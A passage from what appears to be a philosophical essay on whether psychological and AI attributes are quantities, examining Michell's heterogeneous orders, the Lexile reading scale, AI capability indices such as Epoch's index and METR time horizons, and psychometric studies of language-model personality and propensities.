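Stenner, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Rasch models*, take encouragement from this history. They say that no attribute was "born quantitative", and that no confirmed quantity has ever turned out to be merely ordinal. The second claim is nearly true by definition, because it leaves out every attribute that scientists tried and failed to confirm as a quantity. Michell answers that temperature's success doesn't show that everything with degrees is a quantity.

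Some critics go further and argue that mental attributes could never be quantities. In 1921 the psychologist Edwin Boring named this the quantity objection. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, finds four different arguments under that name:

- An object must get its level of a quantity from the levels of its parts, as a rod gets its length, and mental attributes don't work this way.
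- We cannot conceive of the levels of a mental attribute as adding up.
- The levels differ in kind, and levels of a quantity differ only in amount.
- Different causes produce different levels, so the levels must differ in kind.

He rejects the first because it would also rule out temperature and density. He doubts the fourth because two vases may be fragile for different reasons, and it would be strange to conclude from that alone that fragility is not a quantity.

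Boring presented the objection as if it were the first argument, but Larroulet Philippi thinks von Kries relied mostly on the second and third. Von Kries expected any impartial person to agree that sensations cannot add up. Fechner evidently disagreed, so this intuition could hardly settle the dispute. The third argument is harder to dismiss, because amounts of different kinds of thing don't add up to an amount of one thing. But von Kries never explained how to tell when two levels differ in kind.

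Alfred Binet, who created the first intelligence scale, wrote in 1905 that it did not measure intelligence but revealed "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for Americans, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Michell (2012) takes Binet to mean that the levels of intelligence are ordered but the differences between them are of different kinds. Michell calls such an attribute a heterogeneous order.

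Michell's clearest example, which he credits to Kant, is the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Each concept includes the next, so the series is ordered. But the difference between humans and other primates cannot be compared in size with the difference between primates and other mammals. Michell thinks a mathematics test is similar. A moderately hard question needs knowledge and strategies that an easy one doesn't, and a very hard question needs different ones still. If he is right, a list of what a pupil can do describes the pupil better than a score, and teaching that helps at one level may not help at another. Pupils' answers could still fit an item response model.

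Michell has also applied the argument to a scale of independence in old age, which lists twelve everyday tasks, such as climbing stairs, bathing and walking. Someone who can do everything another person can, plus one more task, is more independent. But being able to climb stairs is a different kind of advantage from being able to bathe, and Michell says there is no uniform "stuff" of independence behind them.

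Larroulet Philippi makes three replies. First, some quantities, such as gravitational force, aren't a kind of stuff. Second, if independence is just a set of abilities, two people who lose different abilities cannot be ranked, so the attribute isn't even fully ordered. This is a fair criticism of calling independence ordinal, but it doesn't support the view that independence is a quantity. His third and main reply is that many psychometricians don't think of an ability as a set of skills. They propose an unobserved attribute that causes people to have the skills, and Michell's argument doesn't apply to that attribute.

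We can test this reply on the scale of independence. Suppose a doctor proposes that people lose the ability to do the tasks in a certain order because their legs get weaker. Leg strength is a force, which a machine can measure in newtons. Differences in strength are all of one kind, even though they affect different kinds of tasks. So a single quantity can explain a varied set of skills, and Larroulet Philippi is right that Michell's argument depends on which attribute we mean. But the doctor is now talking about strength rather than independence, and already knows from physics that force is a quantity. A psychologist who proposes a single cause for skill in both fractions and algebra has no such assurance, and Michell asks how a uniform cause could supply such different knowledge.

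The reply therefore leaves it possible that abilities are quantities, but does not make it likely. Larroulet Philippi accepts much of this. He says psychologists who propose a quantity must build and test an exact theory of it, and he cites critics who complain that few do.

### The Lexile framework

His model for such research is Charles Richter's work on earthquakes. Before 1935, people rated earthquakes by a mixture of effects, including panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground. Richter proposed that each earthquake has a single magnitude, which accounts for the largest swing recorded by a standard seismometer after correcting for distance. This led to predictions that could fail. Stations in different places should give an earthquake the same magnitude, and an earthquake that produces ten times the swing of another at one distance should do so at every distance. Richter kept to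 southern California so that other conditions would be similar. Later research revealed problems with his scale and led to better ones.

The best candidate in psychology is the Lexile framework for reading, which Larroulet Philippi also discusses without claiming that it has succeeded. A computer program rates a text by how rare its words are and how long its sentences are. Readers get ratings on the same scale, in Lexiles (L), and a version of Rasch's model predicts a reader's success from the difference between the two ratings. If a reader improves by 200L and moves to a text 200L harder, their success rate should stay the same, wherever on the scale they started. Stenner and colleagues conjecture that only quantities could satisfy this condition across the whole scale, but they acknowledge that they have not proved it.

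The test of the program covered 719 articles and about 1.35 million computer-generated questions in which readers filled in missing words. The program's ratings correlated at 0.968 with ratings calculated from readers' answers, and the typical error was about 90L. The theory predicted 74.53% correct answers overall, and readers got 74.27%. One boy, who read 347 articles over four years, was expected to get 73.5% right and got 71.7%.

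This is far more than most test developers can offer, because the difficulty of a text comes from the text and not from the fit of the model. But the figures don't show whether the steps are equal, because a scale with very unequal steps could produce a correlation just as high, as in the earlier example of squared difficulties. An error of 90L is also large for a test of equal steps. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the program will put two articles that are really 100L apart in the wrong order about one time in five.

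The close match in overall success is even weaker evidence. The system offered students articles within 100L of their level and aimed for 75% correct. Suppose we moved everything rated 800L, both readers and texts, to 600L, and left 400L and 1,200L where they were. Readers and texts that had equal ratings before would still have equal ratings, and their success rate would still be 75%. The spacing matters only when a reader and a text have different ratings. On the Lexile scale, for example, an 800L reader with a 500L text should do as well as a 1,300L reader with a 1,000L text. Results for large gaps like these, at many points on the scale, would be much more informative than an overall average.

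Williamson (2015), in *Measuring Academic Growth Contextualizes Text Complexity*, says that the Lexile scale has equal intervals because it combines two anchor points with Rasch's model and a theory of reading. As the thermometers filled with different liquids show, fixing two points does not make the intervals between them equal. Any equal spacing has to come from the model and the theory, and Kyngdon's analysis of Lexile difficulties, mentioned earlier, did not support it. Williamson, Stenner and one of Stenner's co-authors work for MetaMetrics, which developed and markets the framework, and this is a good reason to want tests by other researchers.

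The program also covers only part of reading. *Using Lexiles Safely* (2015) points out that the program relies on simple stand-ins for difficulty and ignores skills such as recognising sarcasm or comparing two writers' purposes. Schneider, Chen and Heneger (2026), in *Text Complexity Versus Task Complexity*, found that the type of question and what it asked readers to do with the text also helped to explain difficulty. Replacing school grade with measures of text complexity improved their model by only 3%. This finding doesn't refute the Lexile study, because that study used a single type of question, but it suggests that the study's results may not apply to reading tests in general.

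The framework makes it possible to test Michell's idea of a heterogeneous order. A researcher could make one passage harder with rarer words and another with longer sentences until the program gave them the same rating. If the rating reflects the demand on a single ability, readers who do equally well on ordinary texts should do equally well on both passages. If people with large vocabularies do better on the first and people with good memories do better on the second, then 100L added by rarer words and 100L added by longer sentences are not amounts of the same thing.

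### A traceable link to the attribute

A scale could pass that test and still not satisfy Uher. In *Psychometrics is Not Measurement*, she argues that measurement requires a documented connection from the attribute to the number, and from the number to a known unit. A laboratory can trace a thermometer's readings through a series of calibrations to the kelvin, and physicists can explain how heat moves the instrument. Even if anxiety were a quantity, researchers would still need to explain how it leads someone to choose 4 on a questionnaire and what amount of anxiety 4 stands for, and they usually can't.

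Supporters of the Lexile framework argue in *Theory-based metrological traceability in education* that a theory of reading can supply the missing links. Their argument is good for texts, because anyone with the program can trace a rating of 1,000L back to particular words and sentences. A reader's rating is harder to trace, because the links between the person's ability and their answers are still missing. A teacher can still use the rating to choose a book, since it shows which texts the person can be expected to read with 75% success.

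## Applying the criteria to AI capability scores

The Lexile framework places readers and texts on one scale, and three current AI scores do the same with models and tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from METR, which tests AI systems, expresses what a model can do as an amount of human working time. A third approach rates models and questions on 18 "general scales", each for a different kind of demand.

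| Score | What evaluators observe | What they infer | A conclusion that needs only an order | A conclusion that needs a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | Average scores on benchmarks | A capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark | This model is more capable than that one | Capability is growing twice as fast as before |
| Time horizon | Success or failure on tasks, and how long people took over them | The task length at which a model succeeds half the time | This model can handle longer tasks than that one | This model is twice as able as that one |
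| General scales | Right and wrong answers, and the demands of each question | An ability level for each kind of demand | The model will fail, because the question demands more than its level | The model gained as much in reasoning as in knowledge |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years at best, because the leading models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link old benchmarks to new ones through the models that took both. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index that Epoch AI publishes now draws on 41. One formula covers all the scores:

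score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve from Rasch's model. The slope α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This is an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

The formula makes the same predictions if we shift or stretch the whole scale, so somebody has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for the public index. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, these choices don't affect which of two gains is larger.

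GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, scores 125.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 15 months later and GPT-5 another 14 months after that. The index therefore rose by 4.2 points in the first period and 20 in the second, which looks like a fivefold increase in pace. But other scales that keep the three models in the same order give very different answers:

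| Scale | Gain in the first period | Gain in the second period | Second pace divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | 4.2 points | 20 points | 5.1 |
| Index with each point worth about 16% less than the one before | 3.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.0 |
| Minutes of human work | 4.4 minutes | 173 minutes | 42 |

The last row uses a formula from Ho and colleagues that converts their capability estimates into METR's time horizons. The middle row fits their observation that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 impressed many people less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later step is about 1.6 times as large on their scale. They suggest that the many releases in between made the later step less noticeable, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Another possibility is that a point near the top of the scale represents less improvement than a point near the bottom.

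The fivefold figure also exaggerates what Epoch AI claims, because it depends on only three models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that leading models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which is wider than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More data would narrow the intervals, but a gentler rescaling could still make 8 and 15 points a year equal. The order of the scores alone can't show whether progress sped up, because the second period starts at the level where the first ends, so neither period's range of scores contains the other's.

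### What a point on the index means

The index's own intervals have a meaning because, on a given benchmark, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in the log-odds of the score. In the units of the 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.21 above GPT-4, and GPT-5 in its high setting is 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the formula is right, the second gain in log-odds was four times the first on every benchmark. On WinoGrande, for example, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4, 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for GPT-5.

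This supports a claim that benchmark performance, expressed in log-odds, improved faster in the second period. It doesn't show that capability improved faster, for the same reason that the log-odds defence of Rasch's model didn't show that pupils gained equal amounts of ability. Gregory Lewis similarly argues in *General capability* (2026) that even a perfect Rasch scale for benchmarks would be "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because it would measure how well models answer the questions, not how good they are at mathematics or coding.

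Even the narrower claim depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-shaped curve, and predicted scores left out of the fit about as well. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. On the straight line, the second gain is only about two-thirds of the first. Lewis thinks swapping one curve for another would change the overall trend little. He thinks the more important assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only an order, as in Mokken's method.

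Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the estimated pace of progress among leading models usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to their main estimate of 0.55. When they added sparse data from before 2023, the estimate fell to 0.42. They then simulated models whose capability grew steadily and found that their method reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This simulation shows how often noise can produce a false acceleration, but not how often uneven spacing would, because the simulated capabilities were on a scale with equal steps.

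### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the index with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. All but the WeirdML index began to rise faster at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

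Another explanation for the bend, which Lewis offers, is a change in the mix of tests. In 2024 evaluators introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. If the tests shifted towards what the new models do best, the index could have bent upwards while general capability grew steadily. Lewis suggests that METR's measure similarly combines two sets of tasks, one very short and one longer, so both measures may be distorted in the same way.

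Epoch AI thinks WeirdML may have stayed on trend because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. It also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models. Both explanations fit the four trends. Evaluators could get better evidence by giving old and new models a set of tests they had chosen before 2024, provided the tests were hard enough for the new models. Even then, the result would concern performance on those tests unless someone had shown that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

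According to a secondary account by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and the benchmark trend in METR's assessment used Anthropic's own version of the index. Describing progress as doubled assumes that the index has equal intervals, unless "doubled" refers to something like hours saved or experiments completed.

Some questions about progress require only that models can be ranked by capability. One is how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level, because compute is a quantity and ranking is enough to tell whether models are at the same level. Ho and colleagues tried to answer this by sorting models into narrow bands of capability. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Their main estimate, a factor of 6, is less secure in one respect, because it assumes that capability rises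 in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

Even the order is uncertain for some models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with this correlation rank nearly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of these reversals are noise, but the rest suggest a partial order, like the one among students with different skills.

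### Time horizons

To calculate a time horizon, METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. Lewis gives the formula as:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's horizon, the human time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This is again an item response model, with the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty.

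Duration is a quantity, since two one-hour tasks take two hours if someone does them one after the other. So one model's horizon can be twice another's. But the minutes measure the tasks, not the model. The horizon labels a model with a task length, much as we could label a military rank with the number of soldiers commanded, so a model with twice the horizon need not have twice the ability.

Lewis shows that treating ability as proportional to minutes gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings. Epoch AI takes logarithms before it looks for acceleration, so it counts steady doubling as steady progress, even though steady doubling is an acceleration when measured in minutes.

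The share of tasks completed is a third measure. Lewis finds that completing another 6% of METR's tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. He suggests this is because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the horizon's logarithm measures ability either.

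The unit also depends on which people are timed on the tasks. According to Lewis, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks that came from METR's code. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, all horizons would shrink by the same factor and their ratios would stay the same. But suppose experts took half as long as the testers on one-hour tasks and an eighth as long on eight-hour tasks. If a model's horizon rose eightfold by the testers' times, from one hour to eight, the same answers would give only a twofold rise by the experts' times, from 30 minutes to one hour.

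Modelling choices make a large difference too:

- **The success rate.** The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 145% of everything before it on the 50% horizon, but only about 40% on the 80% horizon.
- **A single slope for all tasks.** Lewis found that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task lowered its horizon by about 25%. A model that does better should not get a worse score. He explains that success falls off more sharply with length among the longer tasks than among the short ones. Once the short failures are gone, the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.
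- **The range of the tasks.** METR's measurements had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, according to Globaia, but METR regards those above 16 hours as less reliable.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The relation is still much looser than the laws that supported treating temperature as a quantity. Both the estimates and the horizon rise from older models to newer ones, so many other spacings of the estimates would also correlate well with the horizon. A more demanding test would fix the spacing now and see whether it predicts the horizons of future models better than rival spacings do.

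### The general scales

The capabilities index estimates the difficulty of a benchmark from the scores of the models that took it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate the questions themselves in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three example questions at every level. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings.

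They gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against each kind of demand. They then used these curves to derive an ability profile for each model. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason at length did better at quantitative and logical reasoning and at understanding people. Comparing profiles can therefore show that neither of two models is ahead overall, which a single index cannot show.

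The profile can also be used to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure, because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. They also trained a statistical predictor on the demand levels and the models' past results. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed predictors that used the text of the questions, especially when the questions came from new tasks or benchmarks.

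This is a demanding test of usefulness, but passing it provides little evidence that the scores measure a quantity. The comparison of profiles uses only the order of levels on each scale, so squaring every level would leave its forecasts unchanged. A predictor that checks only whether each demand is above some threshold would also make the same forecasts. By Lewis's calculation, the capabilities index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so much of its predictive success would remain if we kept only the ranks. For both scores, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

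Zhou and colleagues describe the levels as a "quantitative range" with no upper limit, and 0 means no demand. A ratio scale needs more than a true zero. A hotel can have zero stars, but a four-star hotel is not twice as good as a two-star one. To show that a level-4 question demands twice as much reasoning as a level-2 question, the researchers would have to say what the extra demand consists of and test whether amounts of it add together.

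The rubrics do meet one of Michell's conditions better than most tests. Other researchers can use them to rate new questions before any model has answered them, so a failed prediction can count against the theory. The theory also separates kinds of difficulty that a total score would mix. For example, a question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Under the rubrics, the extra sums raise the question's rating for "volume" but not its rating for quantitative reasoning.

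### What research on validity has tested

Other researchers have asked whether benchmark scores reflect capabilities at all, and some have used factor analysis, a method from psychology. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor found in these studies is largely a proxy for model size. In his alternative model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence scores with some error. This model gave a more parsimonious fit to the data than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on new benchmarks better than a rival method based on model size. These results are good evidence about how many capabilities to distinguish and how to separate them from size. They don't show that the capabilities are quantities, because a capability could increase with size, which is a quantity, and still be merely ordered.

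Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to start from an explicit theory of capability. They compare several theories, some of which don't treat capability as a quantity. In a cognitive diagnostic model, for example, a test-taker has or lacks each of several skills, and a question such as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Under this theory, a model that can only add and a model that can only subtract can't be ranked against each other. Jo and Wilson also show that evaluators with different theories can draw different conclusions from the same results. They ask evaluators to state and justify their assumptions, which would at least make the quantity hypothesis explicit.

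In the philosophical paper *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) ask researchers to define the conclusion they want, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence on each condition and narrow the conclusion to fit. If the conclusion is that AI progress has doubled its pace, one condition would be that capability is a quantity and that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. If nobody had evidence for that condition, the claim would have to be narrowed to one about benchmark scores.

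Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to the question of additive structure. He proposes that evaluators use the theory behind conjoint measurement to decide when numbers represent a real structure among AI systems. For example, they could map "is at least as capable as" among systems onto "greater than or equal to" among numbers. That relation alone would yield an ordinal scale, and a richer scale would need further observable relations. The paper outlines a research programme, and none of these four works lists a test of additive structure among its results.

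### A crucial test for machines

Evaluators could run such a test by adapting the experiment on ability and motivation. Suppose a program generates logic puzzles that take 12, 8 or 4 steps to solve. The evaluators give them to one model and limit its reasoning to 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which language models write. These imaginary success rates show what a failure would look like:

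| Reasoning limit | 12 steps | 8 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 4,000 tokens | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 16,000 tokens | 60% | 85% | 95% |

Scores always rise with the token limit and fall with the number of steps, so independence holds. The middle limit with 12 steps scores higher than the lowest limit with 8 (30% against 20%), and the highest limit with 8 steps scores higher than the middle one with 4 (85% against 80%). If the two factors add, the highest limit with 12 steps must then score higher than the lowest limit with 4. It scores lower (60% against 70%), so double cancellation fails.

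This failure wouldn't show that either factor is merely ordered, since tokens and steps can be counted whatever the table contains. It would probably happen because the model can solve four-step puzzles in so few tokens that the limit hardly matters there. Evaluators could use this first experiment to learn how computing effort and difficulty combine. It wouldn't test whether the model's ability is a quantity, because the ability stays the same throughout.

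To test ability, they would replace the token limits with versions of a model that the developer saved at different points in training. The number of tokens would now stay fixed, and the order of the success rates would show whether the differences between versions trade off consistently against the differences between puzzles. The design would have these stages:

1. Use the first experiment to choose a rule for how the factors combine, then fix the rule, the puzzles and the analysis before testing the saved versions.
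2. Test at least four versions on at least four levels of difficulty, many times in each combination and with new puzzles each time.
3. Check that the versions have the same order at every level of difficulty, then check the cancellation conditions for the chosen rule.
4. Simulate several merely ordered abilities and count how often they would pass.
5. Repeat the test with a different family of puzzles and see whether the versions have the same spacing.

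The last stage matters most for general capability. If the gap between the second and third versions is twice the gap between the first and second on logic puzzles, a single quantity of ability should produce the same ratio on planning problems. If ability were merely ordered, there would be no reason to expect the ratios to match. Matching ratios would still need careful interpretation, because training might happen to improve two separate skills in the same proportions.

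Evaluators testing AI models avoid several obstacles that psychologists face with people. They can start every run from the same state, so the model doesn't tire or remember earlier puzzles. They can fill every cell of a table using one model instead of averaging over different people. They can return to exactly the same token limit or saved version, which answers part of Trendler's complaint that mental attributes are beyond experimental control. With 10,000 runs in each cell, true success rates of 52% and 48% would almost never come out in the wrong order, and a table with four rows and four columns would take 160,000 runs.

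Repetition doesn't remove every error. Jo and Wilson point out that language models respond systematically to wording, context and settings. A model that misreads one phrase will misread it in most of 10,000 runs, so the rate will look precise but be misleading. Evaluators would need to vary the wording at random within each cell. They would also need to check that a longer token limit actually leads to more reasoning and doesn't make the model switch to a different method, which would change the factor in kind as well as in amount.

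The same difficulty is more serious for the saved versions. An experimenter can choose a version but can't add a known amount of ability to it. Between two versions, a model may learn new facts, pick up a trick for one type of puzzle and make fewer careless mistakes. If those changes help on different puzzles, the versions may form what Michell calls a heterogeneous order, in which the differences between versions have no common unit.

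Machines allow an experiment that is almost impossible with people. The Rasch paradox concerns what would happen to measured distances if testers could reduce the random error in answers. Evaluators can adjust some of this randomness through temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model chooses less likely words. They could test the same saved versions at several temperatures and compare the measured gaps between the versions. If lowering the temperature stretched every gap by the same factor, the relative spacing would stay the same. If the ratios between the gaps changed, at least some of the measured spacing would depend on the setting, though evaluators would have to rule out that temperature had changed the versions' abilities as well as their errors.

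Until someone runs tests like these, evaluators can often report progress without a scale of capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs from different models side by side. For example, an evaluator could report that a model completes a certain kind of software repair in 80% of attempts, compared with 50% for its predecessor. Success rates and milestone dates are already quantities, and a company deciding whether to use the model for such repairs needs to know the success rate more than how much capability increased.

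## Applying the criteria to AI preferences and dispositions

A company choosing a model may care about its dispositions as well as its success rate, for example whether it takes risks or answers questions it should decline. Before asking whether a disposition has ordered degrees or is a quantity, we need to ask whether there is one stable attribute at all. A model that fails a logic puzzle has at least failed at a task, but a model asked to rate "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5 will produce a number even if it has no tendency for the number to reflect.

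Suppose a model is cautious with money and reckless with medical advice, and a change to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) reverses both. We could still average its answers into a caution score, but the model would have no single level of caution to rank or measure.

### Personality questionnaires

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two questionnaires on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To get many sets of answers from each model, they combined 50 short biographies, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale. They used each of the 1,250 combinations for both questionnaires.

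Models trained to follow instructions did far better than base models, which lack that training. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90 for GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, but about zero for the base versions of Llama 2. In the better models, as in people, higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores, and higher openness scores went with higher creativity scores.

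These results show that scores on one questionnaire predict scores on others. If the biography in a prompt suggests a shy person, a capable model will give shy answers to both questionnaires. The correlation then shows that the model plays a part consistently, but not that the model itself is shy, because the prompts created the differences. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits the claim of validity to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

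In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) examined answers to individual items and found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". A model that answered 4 to everything would score 3.4 for extraversion on a test with seven extraverted items and three introverted ones, but 2.6 if those numbers were swapped. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89% of people in a sample of about a million, and the other two models had an even stronger one.

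In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave each model 100 personas and a 60-item questionnaire. People's answers to it fall into five clusters, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, was still 0.90 or more for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people. Alpha is high when the answers on a scale rise and fall together. If some personas were cheerful and others gloomy, and every answer depended only on that, all five scales could be reliable while reflecting a single difference. On a standard index of fit to the five-factor model, people scored 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, well below the usual threshold of 0.95, so a model's failure to reach the threshold is weaker evidence against a five-trait structure than the missing clusters are.

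*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with three GPT models on a general personality questionnaire and one about "dark" traits such as sadism. GPT-3.5's scores on all the dark traits rose with its scores for honesty and humility, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations were negative, from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but given these correlations, that score may not indicate a safety problem. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have accepted the questionnaires for GPT-4. The individual answers did not support doing so. On the general questionnaire, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which suggests that it reflected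 wording rather than personality.

| Study | What varied between sets of answers | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Biographies and wording | Correlations between total scores |
| Sühr and colleagues | Personas, or the answer to the first question | Clusters of individual items |
| Peereboom and colleagues | Temperature, which controls randomness | Clusters of items, and total scores |

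The first two studies both tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat and found high reliability. The findings are compatible because total scores can be consistent, and can correlate sensibly with one another, even when the items lack the structure implied by the scores' names.

Models could still have stable dispositions even though the clusters are missing. The five human factors describe differences between people. Someone who filled in the same questionnaire 400 times would score about the same on extraversion each time, and the small variations in their answers need not form five clusters. If a model is like one person, Peereboom and colleagues' results could come from a stable disposition plus random noise. They acknowledge this possibility but argue that the dark traits should still correlate negatively with honesty. This reply is weak because those expected correlations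 also describe differences between people.

Later work has moved from questionnaires towards behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues had already used adjectives in the prompt to request nine levels of each trait, and reported that this also changed the social media posts a model wrote. Serapio-García says the method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*). *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) examines how changing the Big Five traits through prompts affects results on capability and safety benchmarks. Such experiments can show that a prompt changes behaviour. To show that it does so by changing a trait, researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the same words affect the questionnaire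 and the benchmark separately.

### Propensities with an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, infer dispositions from choices that can be right or wrong. In an ability model, more ability always helps. But a propensity, their term for a systematic tendency, can be too strong as well as too weak. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so both miss the second, which has the highest average value.

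Each question therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is the S-shaped curve from Rasch's model, and a determines how sharply the chance of success falls at the limits. The researchers choose A so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and adjust a so that the chance is close to 50% at either limit. If the upper limit is infinite, more of the propensity never lowers the chance of success, and the formula becomes an ordinary item response model.

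In the example with the three bets, the limits are −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives these chances of choosing the best option:

| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 set the limits for each question, using rubrics with levels from −3 to +3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then estimated each model's propensity from its pattern of successes and failures. They studied risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They also used system prompts to push twelve models towards each of seven levels. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity, but at only 0.60 for GPT-4o on extraversion.

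This is good evidence that the method can detect an order. It also means that a propensity score describes a model together with its prompt, so a score reported without the prompt is incomplete.

The formula subtracts one level from another, so the spacing between levels must be meaningful as well as their order. Suppose we cube every level, which preserves the order but changes the spacing. The limits of −3 and 1 become −27 and 1, and the middle of the band becomes −13. That is about −2.4 on the original scale, instead of −1, so the ideal amount of risk aversion depends on which scale we use. Researchers could test the spacing by adapting the earlier work on unfolding theory. If two questions have equally wide bands and equal slopes, a model should do better on the one whose midpoint is closer to its own propensity.

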